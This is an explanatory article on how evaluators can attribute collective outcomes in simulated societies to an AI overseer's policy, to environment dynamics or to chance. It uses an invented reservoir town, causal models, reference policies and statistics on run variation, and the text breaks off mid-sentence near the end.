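# Attributing Collective Outcomes to an Overseeing AI's Decisions

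## The question an evaluator has to answer

In AI research, attribution is the task of working out how far an AI model's decision-making caused a later outcome. This becomes difficult when the outcome involves a whole society. Researchers now put AI models in charge of simulated populations or groups of human players, and let the models set rules, quotas, taxes or permissions. A model in that position is an *overseer*. The other actors, human or artificial, are the *population agents*, who respond to the overseer and to one another. The *environment dynamics* are the rules by which the world around them changes, such as how fish breed, prices move and rain falls. When such a society ends badly, an evaluator has to determine whether the overseer was at fault.

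*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar et al., 2025) describes a small society of this kind. Four people share a pool of 200 units. In every round, the overseer hands out some of the pool, each player keeps part of what they receive and returns the rest, and the returned units grow by 40%. If the players keep too much, the pool empties and the game stops. The overseer was a neural network trained by trial and error, against imitations of human players, to maximize the players' total takings. Forty groups played under it for up to 40 rounds. In 65% of the games, the pool lasted to the final round with at least one player still taking part. In the rest, it ran out. Both outcomes occurred under the same overseer and the same rules, so the outcome of a single game is weak evidence about the overseer.

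An empty pool is an *emergent outcome*, a pattern in the whole society that arises from many separate choices and that no single actor chose. The standard example is Schelling's model of segregation, in which households move when too few neighbours belong to their own group, and a mixed neighbourhood can end up divided. Language models behave similarly. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had populations of 24 agents play a game in random pairs, where agents scored points for picking the same letter as their partner. Whole populations settled on one letter, and some letters won more often than others even when the agents had shown no preference on their first move. Testing the agents one at a time would have missed this. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) point out that agents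 can each pursue their own objectives competently and still produce an inefficient, biased or unstable result together.

A collective pattern does not identify its own cause, because different rules of behaviour can generate the same pattern, as Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*. A striking result from simulated towns run by commercial models, such as those in Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, is therefore not yet a finding about the models, and Emergence AI does not present it as one.

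### The reservoir town and three explanations

In the reservoir town, an invented example, fifty simulated households draw water from one reservoir, and an overseer sets quotas every week for 52 weeks. The bad outcome is that the reservoir runs dry. A *run* is one history of the town from the first week to the last. Suppose that the reservoir runs dry in one run.

The explanation may lie in the overseer's *policy*, its rule for turning observations into decisions, usually with some randomness. "Cut the quotas when the water is low, otherwise leave them alone" is a policy, and the quota for week 10 is one decision made under it. Blaming the policy means claiming that a different policy would have kept water in the reservoir.

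Or the environment dynamics may explain the outcome. Perhaps so little rain reaches this valley, and fifty households need so much water, that the reservoir would have emptied under any quotas the overseer could have set. Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that rules, resource limits, the order in which agents act and the starting conditions can largely determine what happens in a simulated society, while researchers often credit the result to the agents' social behaviour.

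The remaining explanation is chance: the policy may be sound and the town viable, but this run may have met a bad combination of events. Shared resources are prone to this. *Deep mechanism design* describes how a self-renewing resource open to many users often has several equilibria, including some in which everyone holds back and the resource survives and others in which everyone overuses it and it does not. In those cases, a little early luck may be enough to determine which equilibrium a group reaches.

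People have long asked the same thing about human leaders. Homicides in Chicago rose 70% between 2014 and 2018 under Mayor Rahm Emanuel, and in *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) ask how much a leader should be blamed for a record like that. They list three reasons why outcomes may correlate with leaders' terms in office: the leaders had an effect, the outcome was following its own trend, or the figures fluctuated at random. These correspond closely to policy, environment dynamics and chance. Using a statistical test, they found strong evidence that national leaders affect their economies and little evidence that chief executives affect their firms' performance. But the test can only establish whether leaders matter in the aggregate. It cannot estimate any one leader's effect with confidence, and evaluators are usually asked about one particular overseer.

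The three explanations can also be true together. For example, the reservoir might run dry because the overseer was slow to cut quotas in a year with little rain, when either prompt cuts or normal rain would have prevented it. Epidemiologists would call the slow cuts and the low rain component causes, a term that *Educational note* traces to Rothman's 1976 model. Neither was sufficient without the other, so the question of which one "really" emptied the reservoir has no answer.

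Asking what percentage of an outcome each cause contributed does not help. The biologist Richard Lewontin explained why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted as Lewontin 2006). If two men each lay bricks, we can divide the credit for the wall by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man's job is mixing mortar and the other's is bricklaying, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick in the wall is no way to divide the credit. An evaluator can still ask what a different policy would have done in the same dry year, and what the same policy would have done in a wetter one.

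### A run written as equations

The evaluator can make these questions more exact by writing the run as a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and independent random noise. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) does this for societies with any number of agents. Its scheme needs one small change for the reservoir town, where households see the quota before they draw water. Let Sₜ be the *state* at the start of week t, meaning everything about the town that affects what happens next, such as the water level, the season and what the households remember. Each week then has three steps.

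- Dₜ = π(Sₜ, Uₜ). The overseer's decision Dₜ comes from its policy π, the part of the state it can observe, and its own randomness Uₜ.
- Hₜ = g(Sₜ, Dₜ, Vₜ). The households' actions Hₜ come from their habits g, the state, the quota, and their own noise Vₜ.
- Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Dₜ, Hₜ, Wₜ). The next state comes from the environment dynamics f, everyone's actions, and the noise in the world Wₜ, such as this week's rain.

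The new state feeds into the next week's decision, and this repeats for 52 weeks. Because the noise terms are independent of one another, a drought that lasts for months has to be modeled as part of the state, not as a series of bad draws of W.

Given a starting state, one draw of all the noise terms produces exactly one history. In a computer program, a researcher can repeat the same draws by reusing the *seed*, a number that fixes them. But *Minimal Local Simulation Foundations for LLM- and VLM-Driven Agents* (2026) describes a small simulated world whose settings expose no seed for the agents' random starting positions and personas, so nobody can repeat a run exactly.

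The policy explanation refers to the function π, the environment dynamics explanation to the function f, and the chance explanation to the particular values that U, V and W took. The function g belongs to the households, not the overseer, so an evaluator asking whether the town was doomed under any overseer has to treat g, like f, as part of what the overseer faced. But households react to quotas, so if a harsh quota leads them to hoard water, the damage passes through g even though it started with π.

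The overseer's own decisions can also be partly random. If its policy π is to gamble occasionally on a generous quota, the extra risk belongs to π because the willingness to gamble is part of the policy, even though the week in which a gamble falls is luck.

The equations also distinguish observing a variable from setting it. In the town's records, strict quotas will tend to coincide with low water because a sensible overseer cuts quotas when the level falls. Someone reading those records could wrongly conclude that strict quotas drain reservoirs. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, describe the same problem in medicine, where a treatment looks harmful because the doctor gives it to the sicker patients. An *intervention* avoids this problem. The evaluator sets the quota directly, written do(Dₜ = d), so that it no longer depends on the water level, and lets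 everything downstream respond. Replacing π with another policy for the whole year is a larger intervention of the same kind.

To answer a *counterfactual* question, an evaluator must do more: use whatever a past run reveals about the noise to work out what would have happened in that same run if something had been different.

### What "the overseer caused it" can mean

Someone who says that the overseer caused the reservoir to run dry may be making any of three claims. The general claim is that the policy raises the risk of a dry reservoir. The run claim is that the policy caused the reservoir to run dry in this run. The decision claim is that one quota, in one week, caused it. Each claim makes an implicit comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes the view that causal statements have the form "this rather than that". For an overseer,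 the "that" is some other policy or decision, and choosing a different one can change the answer.

Courts already distinguish general causal claims from individual ones. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, saying that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. As Dawid and Musio recount, the plaintiffs had to show first that Lipitor can cause diabetes and then that it had caused theirs. The court found the general claim unproven for doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams and open to consideration at 80. In the two test cases, it found that the evidence offered could not establish the individual claim.

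To test the general claim, the evaluator runs the town many times under each policy and compares how often the reservoir runs dry. Dawid and Musio argue that questions of this sort need only well-designed experiments, not counterfactuals. The answer holds for the range of weather and households that the runs covered.

The run claim is harder. Under the "but for" test that lawyers use, as stated in *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023), an exposure caused an outcome if and only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the exposure, and frequencies may provide almost no information about it.

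Koster and colleagues also tested a simple rule that shared out the pool in proportion to what each player had just returned. Under that rule 60% of 40 games lasted to the end, against 65% under the trained network, so 16 games failed under the proportional rule and 14 under the network. These rates don't show how many of the network's 14 failed groups would have survived under the proportional rule. If both rates are exact and the network's 40 groups played again under the proportional rule, 16 would fail. Those 16 might include all 14 of the groups that had failed before, in which case none of them lost its pool because the network was used instead. Or all 16 might come from the 26 groups that had succeeded, in which case the proportional rule would have saved all 14.

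An evaluator who knew the equations could work out what would have happened by keeping the noise the same and changing the policy. But Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that several structural causal models can fit all the observations and still imply different counterfactuals. Choosing among them requires assumptions about how the noise works, which more observations of the same kind will not supply.

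The "but for" test has trouble with cases that philosophers call preemption. In the encyclopedia's example, a patient with a terminal disease dies of an accidental overdose of morphine. The disease would have killed her without the morphine, yet nearly everyone agrees that the morphine was a cause of her death. The same problem could arise in the town if careless quotas emptied the reservoir in summer and a drought would have emptied it by week 52 anyway. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* reports a related ambiguity in the phrase "attributable to", which may refer to the extra cases a factor adds or to all the cases in which it played a part. Philosophers and statisticians have not agreed on a general mathematical definition of causation in single cases, according to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026). An evaluator can avoid much of this trouble by specifying the outcome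 exactly. "Dry by the end of week 52" and "dry in summer" are different outcomes, and the overseer may have caused only one of them.

To assess the decision claim, the evaluator keeps the run unchanged up to the week in question, changes that week's quota and works out how the rest would have gone. Triantafyllou and colleagues call the result the total counterfactual effect. For a recorded run τ with outcome Y, it is E[Y_d | τ] − Y(τ). The first term is the expected outcome if the decision had been d, given everything recorded in the run, and the second is the actual outcome. In one of their examples, from a simulator of sepsis treatment, a clinician follows an AI assistant's advice at step 10 and the treatment later fails. They estimate that if the clinician had overridden the advice at that step, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of 82%. Counting success as 1 and failure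 as 0, the effect is 0.82.

Either the run claim or the decision claim can be true without the other. Suppose every quota in the reservoir town was slightly too generous. The reservoir would still have run dry if the overseer had tightened only one of them, so the policy caused the outcome but no single decision did. Now suppose a good overseer allows a generous quota for one week when rain is forecast, but the rain does not come. That quota may have made the difference between a low reservoir and an empty one, even if the policy behind it empties reservoirs less often than any alternative.

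## Choosing what the overseer is compared with

If a reservoir runs dry in 70% of runs under the overseer, the evaluator must subtract how often it runs dry under another policy, called the *reference policy*, to measure the overseer's effect. The reference policy takes the overseer's place while the households, the valley and the range of weather stay the same.

Suppose the evaluator of the reservoir town runs 20 simulated years under each of four policies. The town and the figures below are invented.

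| Policy in charge | Runs that end dry, out of 20 | Risk the overseer adds by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer | 14 (70%) | |
| No overseer | 12 (60%) | 10 percentage points |
| A fixed rule | 6 (30%) | 40 percentage points |
| The best policy found | 1 (5%) | 65 percentage points |

The same overseer adds 10, 40 or 65 points of risk, and all three figures are correct.

### The candidates

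Removing the overseer shows whether putting it in charge changed anything, but the evaluator first has to decide what its absence means. The right comparison is a town that goes through the same 52 weeks with nobody setting quotas. If the evaluator instead compared the town at the end of the year with the town at the start, they would attribute natural changes, such as the dry season, to the overseer. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), a paper on training agents to avoid side effects, gives the moving hands of a clock as an example of a change that a starting-state comparison counts against the agent. The town without an overseer could end the year in many different states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) deals with this problem in chaotic worlds by using a distribution of "no action" outcomes as its baseline.

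This reference misleads when the simulated households cannot do what real ones would do without a ruler. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people often organize themselves to look after a shared resource. If the simulated households cannot talk or bargain, the simulated town without an overseer will look worse than a real town without one. The choice of population can also reverse the direction of an effect. Letting players pay to punish one another raises contributions to a common fund in human groups, but *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that it lowered contributions in four of the nine language models that allowed the comparison.

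Comparing the overseer with a fixed rule, such as "halve every quota when the reservoir is below half full", shows whether its judgment adds anything to a one-line instruction. The result depends heavily on which rule the evaluator picks. In Koster and colleagues' tests, 60% of pools lasted to the end under the proportional rule, 5% under equal shares, and 30% under an even mix of the two. The network's 65% is an improvement of 5, 60 or 35 points, respectively. For a fair test, the evaluator should use the strongest simple rule available and spend some effort tuning it.

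Comparing the overseer with random decisions tests only whether the overseer does any good by responding to conditions in the town. The evaluator can shuffle the overseer's own quotas among the weeks, so that they no longer respond to the water level. If the reservoir runs dry just as often, the overseer's timing did no good. But doing better than the shuffled quotas proves little, because shuffling may cause damage that no competent manager would.

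Replacing the overseer with another model can show whether a problem is specific to the original. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model acted as a planner, setting taxes for up to 100 simulated workers that were also language models. The economy reached 90.0% of the maximum welfare score with a small Llama model, 97.84% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 98.20% with GPT-4o. However, *LLM Economist* describes changing the model used in the simulation, not just the planner's model, so some of the gap may come from differences in how the workers responded. An evaluator comparing overseers should keep the population fixed. If two overseers do equally badly, both could still be at fault, because they may share a flaw.

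Comparing the model with a human suits a town that is considering replacing its water manager. However, a person cannot play hundreds of simulated years, and the result depends on which person plays. The comparison is also misleading if the human can see a rain forecast that the model cannot.

The best policy found shows how much of the harm someone could have prevented, though the search may have missed a better one. The policy can also look better than it is. If the evaluator tries hundreds of policies on the same 20 years of weather and keeps the one that does best, its result will be partly due to happening to suit those years. The single dry run in the table is a reliable sign of how well the chosen policy works only if the evaluator tested it on weather not used to choose it.

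### Two published comparisons

The main test in *LLM Economist* used two references. The planner set marginal tax rates, the revenue went back to the workers in equal shares, and the score was the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's income so that poorer workers counted for more. One reference was the US federal tax schedule of 2024. The other came from the economist Emmanuel Saez's theory of optimal taxation, in which the best marginal rate is

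τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + αe).

G is the weight society gives to an extra dollar for the taxpayers above that point, compared with an extra dollar for everyone. α describes how incomes are distributed there, and e, the elasticity, measures how strongly people's incomes respond to the share they keep. Because e changes when the rates change, the formula needs a reasonable tax schedule to start from. Karten and colleagues started from the planner's own solution. In the version with seven tax brackets, they could not estimate a single elasticity, so they varied the rates around that solution and kept the best result.

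The planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over the US rates, and the "Saez" schedule raised it by 114%. The Saez schedule scored higher in both tax comparisons the paper reports, although the abstract describes the planner as improving on Saez solutions. The 93% is weak evidence of skill, since Congress did not write the federal schedule for these workers or to maximize this score. The comparison with Saez is more informative but also biased. A search that starts from the planner's schedule will rarely end with a worse one and may miss a much better one further away, so the planner's shortfall of about a tenth is closer to a minimum for what it missed than to a full measure.

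An older experiment compared its overseer with two extremes, no policy and an optimized policy. *Exploring the opportunities and challenges of using large language models* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 the role of a public agency in a simulation of European land use. The agency adjusted a tax on meat to try to hold meat production at its starting level while demand rose for 70 years. The optimized policy was a sequence of tax changes found by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. With no policy, production overshot the target by about 140% in year 70. Under an agent that wrote out its reasoning before acting, the overshoot peaked at between 100% and 120%. The optimized policy kept production close to the target throughout.

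The agent's decisions worked better than doing nothing but much worse than the optimum found by a genetic algorithm, which had more information. The modelers had left demand out of the agent's prompt because the agent kept confusing its target with the level of demand. The genetic algorithm scored complete histories in which demand had already risen, so its tax changes were fitted to a future that no agency could have seen. Some of the gap therefore comes from missing information rather than bad judgment. A fairer upper benchmark would be the best rule that reacts only to what the agent can observe.

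Zeng and colleagues also recorded the agent's explanations of its results. When production first overshot, the agent blamed its earlier tax cut, although the modelers could see that rising demand was the main driver. An overseer's account of what it caused therefore can't replace a reference run. The paper also describes the agents' caution as closely resembling human decision-making, but this remains an impression because none of its six agent types was a human official. Limited access to the model also made it difficult to do many repeat runs.

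### Blame, deployment and missed prevention

Negligence law has a settled reference for assigning blame. *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability* (Shavell, 2024) explains that a speeding driver is liable only if the accident would not have happened had the driver obeyed the speed limit. Shavell thinks this is often too hard to prove and proposes asking instead whether the accident would have happened if the driver had not been driving. In the reservoir town, following the fixed rule corresponds to obeying the speed limit, and having no overseer corresponds to not driving.

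If water engineers regard the fixed rule as the least a competent manager would do, the 40-point figure is the one that supports blame. The 10-point figure suggests that the town was in trouble anyway, which is a better defense for a bystander than for a manager. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a passer-by with no duty of care who leaves a patient untreated, and the patient dies. The natural comparison is with no treatment, so the passer-by failed to help but did no harm. When a doctor omits a treatment that the guidelines require, the natural comparison is with that treatment. Similarly, in Anglo-American law, failing to prevent harm usually creates liability only for people with a special duty to prevent it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. An overseer whose whole job is to set quotas is in the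 doctor's position.

Some philosophers would prefer a definition of harm that depends less on the choice of reference. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) counts an event as harmful only if it leaves someone below a default level of well-being. But the paper acknowledges that its verdicts depend heavily on where that default is set, so the evaluator still has to justify the default.

These figures describe the policy's risk over many runs. For blame in a single dry run, Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, propose the probability of necessity, the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both occurred. If p₁ is the rate of bad outcomes with the cause and p₀ the rate without it, then

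PN = 1 − p₀/p₁.

For a dry run under the overseer, the formula gives 14% against no overseer, 57% against the fixed rule and 93% against the best policy found. It assumes that the evaluator assigned the policies independently of conditions in the town, which is easy to do in a simulation. It also assumes that the overseer never saves a reservoir that would have run dry under the reference, which is harder to believe and, as the games of Koster and colleagues showed, cannot be confirmed from failure rates alone. If, compared with no overseer, the overseer ruined eight towns and saved six, the true figure is 8 in 14, or 57%, and the formula's 14% is only a lower bound.

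Richens and colleagues show why this matters with two treatments for a disease that kills 50% of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while the second cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but 10% of those given the second die from it when they would have lived untreated.

Deciding whether to deploy the overseer needs less theory: the town council should compare it with whatever would otherwise run the reservoir. If the alternative is to leave the reservoir unmanaged, the relevant difference is 10 points, or two runs in twenty, which could easily be chance. If the council could adopt the fixed rule now, the difference is 40 points and it should adopt the rule. Goyal and colleagues suggest that designers also look at the probability of sufficiency, 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀), which here is the chance that the overseer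 would empty a reservoir that would have survived under the reference. On the same assumptions, this probability is 25% when the reference is no overseer and 57% when it is the fixed rule.

The 65-point figure shows a missed chance to prevent harm and is a good reason to improve or replace the overseer. It supports blame only if somebody could have known of the better policy at the time.

### Settling the outcome in advance

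The choice of outcome can change an effect as much as the choice of reference. In the games that Koster and colleagues ran, the network's 5-point lead over the proportional rule comes from counting a game as a success if the pool lasted with at least one player still active. If success requires all four players to be active, the proportional rule never succeeded, while the network succeeded in more than half of the games where its pool lasted. In the same games, the total that players took home, which the network's training rewarded, was about 150% higher under the network than under the proportional rule.

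The evaluator should therefore write down the outcome measure, and the threshold at which it counts as bad, before seeing the results. "Dry" might mean empty or too low for the pumps. Goyal and colleagues recommend reporting results at several thresholds, because a cause may matter for extreme outcomes but very little for common ones. This is reasonable as long as the evaluator reports the results at every threshold, not only the most striking ones.

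The evaluation also needs a fixed time horizon. In the land-use experiment, the agent that reasoned first was far over its target in year 70. When the simulation continued with demand held steady, the overshoot shrank almost to zero. An evaluator would therefore call the agent a near-failure at year 70 but a success based only on the final years.

Finally, the reference policy should have the same powers and information as the overseer. If the overseer can change quotas only once a week and cannot see the forecast, the reference policy should work under the same limits. Otherwise the comparison mixes the quality of the decisions with differences in powers and information. A council choosing between a model and a human manager with better instruments may still want to compare the two as they are, instruments included, but then it should not attribute the whole difference to the model's judgment.

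An evaluator who chooses which outcome to compare after seeing the results will usually find an apparent difference. Suppose that two policies are identical and the evaluator compares them on 20 unrelated measures, such as the lowest water level, the number of complaints and the gap between rich and poor households. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An evaluator who reports only the measure with the false alarm will attribute to the overseer a harm it did not cause.

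### Studying only the runs that went badly

Investigations usually begin with a disaster, and an evaluator who then studies only disasters cannot see how the policies' failure rates differ. Of the 80 runs in the table, 33 ended dry, and among those 33 every policy has a failure rate of 100%. The evaluator might find a generous spring quota in all 14 of the overseer's dry runs. If the overseer's six surviving runs also had generous spring quotas, then the quotas do not explain why some reservoirs ran dry and others did not.

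Selection can also make two unrelated causes appear connected. Suppose only careless quotas or a drought can empty the reservoir, and the two occur independently. If the reservoir emptied despite careful quotas, there must have been a drought. Someone who reads only the runs in which the reservoir emptied will therefore find that careful quotas always came with drought, and may conclude that careful quotas do not work.

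Rerunning only the failures can also make an ineffective correction look useful. Suppose the evaluator restarts the overseer's 14 dry runs with new random events and a "corrected" overseer in charge. Even if the correction changed nothing, each run would have a 30% chance of surviving, so about four of the 14 would end with water in the reservoir, and the evaluator would credit the correction with rescuing them. Restarting the six surviving runs as well would expose the mistake, because about four of those would run dry.

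## Measuring how much outcomes vary by chance

In the invented reservoir town, the overseer's 20 runs did not all end the same way, even though its policy never changed. An evaluator needs to know how much runs vary under the same policy before attributing a difference between two runs to their policies.

### Where the randomness comes from

A run usually has four sources of randomness. Starting conditions vary, including the water level in week 1 and the personality assigned to each household. Events also vary, especially the rain. The order of turns may vary, which matters when water is scarce and the households that go first leave less for the others. Finally, language models choose their words partly at random. At each step, the model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting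 called the temperature controls how strongly the program favors the most likely tokens.

Random sampling of a model's output can by itself reverse the model's decision. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), language-model agents judged whether financial returns in artificial data were predictable, and each agent judged the same data samples three times. Two runs on the same sample disagreed 12% of the time for a model called Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. If each of an overseer's weekly quotas independently had a 12% chance of differing between two runs under identical conditions, the runs would agree on all 52 quotas only about 0.1% of the time.

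Outcomes can still vary when the temperature is set to 0, so that the program always takes the most likely token. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) studied committees of language models that deliberate before making a recommendation, in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*. On the researchers' own machines, with all randomness switched off, exact reruns were identical. But when they reworded the scenario slightly without changing its meaning, the conversations diverged and often ended in a different recommendation. Models that a company hosts can vary even between exact reruns at temperature 0. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that for two models, conversations differed more from run to run at temperature 0 than at some higher temperatures.

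*Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) describes how a tiny numerical change can switch which token a model picks when two are almost tied for first place. The chosen token enters the shared transcript, which every later agent reads. Those agents may ignore or repair the altered text, or they may repeat it and base a vote on it. So although a deterministic run is repeatable, it is only one of the histories that the policy could have produced. To see others, the evaluator has to vary something, such as the rain or the wording of the prompts.

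### How feedback turns small differences into different histories

If fifty households made their choices independently, most of the randomness would average out, because one household's heavy use would offset another's thrift. Feedback between households prevents this. Suppose a dry third week leads a few households to hoard water. The water level falls, and their neighbours notice and start hoarding too. In another run, it rains that week and nobody starts hoarding.

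A standard example from probability theory shows how much outcomes can vary by chance. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this 1,000 times. Every possible number of red draws, from 0 to 1,000, is equally likely. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads would be between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. Both processes start with even odds, but each draw from the urn changes the odds of the next one.

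The best-known experiment on how much outcomes vary by chance in human groups is MusicLab. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without any information about others' choices. The rest were each placed in a "world" and saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Each of the two experiments had eight such worlds, which all started with zero downloads and drew their participants at random from the same pool.

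The worlds produced different hits. For each song, Salganik and colleagues averaged the differences in its share of downloads between every pair of worlds. The average was larger between worlds with download counts than between random halves of the group that chose independently. It was larger still in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Someone who had seen only one world could easily have attributed its hits to the merits of the songs.

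Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the design with populations of agents running 13 language models. The agents read the titles and lyrics of newly generated songs. When they could not see one another's recommendations, two groups of 720 agents ranked the songs almost identically. When they could see how many recommendations each song had, worlds running the same model diverged. Where the program also sorted the songs by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents choosing independently did, for all 13 models.

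In the human data, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 worlds. The language models did not consistently correct in this way, so an evaluator cannot count on a longer run to undo the effects of early chance events. The comparison with humans is loose, since people heard music and the models read lyrics. More capable models were less prone to herding, and three of the 13 models were slightly more predictable than humans when the songs were sorted by popularity. The amount of chance variation therefore depends on the population, so the evaluator has to measure it for the population in the simulation.

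Some simulated societies vary little from run to run. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, simulated 30 days of a technology forum 30 times, changing only the random seed. The number of comments averaged 904 with a standard deviation of 46, or 5%. In 30 separate months of the real forum, it averaged 733 with a standard deviation of 263, or 36%. The real months also varied because the news and the membership changed, whereas the simulation fixed the rates at which users joined and left. The simulated agents had no memory of their own, which probably weakened feedback. The number of comments is also a total of hundreds of separate choices, while a hit song or an empty reservoir depends on the direction the whole group takes. An evaluator who took the simulation's 5% as the natural variation of a real forum would mistake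 ordinary differences between months for the effects of a policy.

### Why the run is the unit of analysis

A single run of the reservoir town covers 50 households over 52 weeks, yielding 2,600 household-weeks of data. But the town has one reservoir, which either runs dry or does not, so the run provides only one observation for estimating how often the policy empties it.

Statisticians use the term *pseudoreplication* for the mistake of counting repeated observations of one experimental unit as separate units. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a simulated network that handles a million packets of data in one run, with one layout and one seed. The researcher has observed one experimental unit a million times. The paper recommends finding the level at which the program draws new conditions, summarizing each unit at that level with one number,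 and doing the statistics on those numbers.

The cost of counting agents depends on how alike they are within a run. If ρ is the correlation between two agents in the same run and m is the number of agents, the variance of their average is larger than it would be for independent agents by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) estimated this factor for groups of eight copies of one model. It reached 1.91, which means the eight agents gave about as much information as four independent ones. With the same correlation of about 0.13, fifty households would give about as much information as seven independent ones, and adding more households could not raise that above eight.

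Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population is one replicate. Their main experiment supports this only indirectly. They found that 30 rounds of conversation changed how the agents answered an unrelated personality questionnaire, but this doesn't show that the agents' answers were correlated. Their direct estimates of the correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, so in some conditions they found no sign of dependence. The stronger reason for counting each run as one replicate is that its households share one reservoir and one year of rain, which would be true even if they never spoke.

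Time steps cause the same problem. De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, had a language model design campaigns to persuade 80 simulated agents to cooperate. In the "governed" mode, a filter rejected campaigns that used fear or misleading claims, and the program then chose a milder campaign from the rest and weakened its effect. A "naive" mode used the filter alone, and an unconstrained mode chose the campaign expected to produce the most cooperation. The paper scores each mode by multiplying cooperation, autonomy, integrity and fairness together. In the main results, the governed mode scored 0.741 ± 0.047 and the naive mode scored 0.733 ± 0.042. The figures after the ± are standard deviations over the last 15 time steps of a single run. They measure fluctuation within that run, so an evaluator cannot use them to judge whether another run would rank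 the two modes in the same order.

Runs can also share too many conditions. If the evaluator runs the town 20 times on one year's rainfall, the runs sample the agents' choices 20 times but the weather only once, so they show only how the overseer does under that year's rainfall.

### What one run and twenty runs can show

Suppose the true risk of a dry reservoir is 70% under the overseer and 30% under the fixed rule, and the evaluator runs each policy once. Both reservoirs run dry with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and both survive with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the two policies give the same result 42% of the time. The overseer correctly looks worse 49% of the time. In the remaining 9% of cases, the overseer's reservoir survives while the fixed rule's runs dry, so the evaluator ranks the policies in the wrong order. Comparing single runs therefore misses a 40-percentage-point difference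 in risk about half the time.

With 20 runs of each, the ranking comes out wrong only about once in 400 evaluations. The size of the difference is much harder to pin down. If k of n runs end dry and p̂ = k/n, the 95% *Wilson interval* for the true risk runs between

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Over many repeated experiments, about 95% of intervals made this way contain the true risk. The overseer's 14 dry runs give an interval of about 0.48 to 0.85, and the fixed rule's six give about 0.15 to 0.52.

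These intervals overlap, but requiring them not to overlap is too strict a test of whether the policies differ, because it treats the overseer's bad luck and the fixed rule's good luck as if both had to be extreme at once. *Fisher's exact test* compares the policies directly. Twenty of the 40 runs ended dry. If the choice of policy made no difference, those 20 could have fallen anywhere among the 40, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, would occur with probability p ≈ 0.026. That is reasonable evidence that the overseer is worse than the fixed rule, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The observed difference is 40 points, and combining the two Wilson intervals by Newcombe's method gives a range of about 9 to 62 points.

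There were 14 dry runs with the overseer and 12 without it. The same test gives p ≈ 0.74, which is almost no evidence of a difference.

In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) replicated the naming game that Ashery and colleagues ran with language models, using a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before any play, the model chose the letter M 68% of the time and Q otherwise, but only seven of 20 populations (35%) settled on M. Twenty runs are too few to conclude that interaction reversed the model's preference, because the Wilson interval for the 35% is 0.18 to 0.57, which includes the 0.5 expected from a fair coin.

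The interval excludes 0.68, so the populations were not following the agents' first choices at the same rate. Downes and colleagues also tried six variants of the program that kept the original third-person instructions, and between 30% and 55% of populations settled on M. The difference between those extremes, 6 and 11 runs out of 20, is compatible with chance (p ≈ 0.20). If all seven versions share one underlying rate and their runs are independent, the runs can be pooled, which gives 56 of 140 populations settling on M, with an interval of 0.32 to 0.48. That would hint at a real lean toward Q, though nobody planned the experiment to test for one. When the instructions instead addressed the model as a player rather than an outside observer, all 20 populations settled on M, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.00.

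### Choosing the number of runs

The evaluator can work out in advance how many runs a comparison needs. If the true risks are p₁ and p₂, the number of runs per policy is roughly

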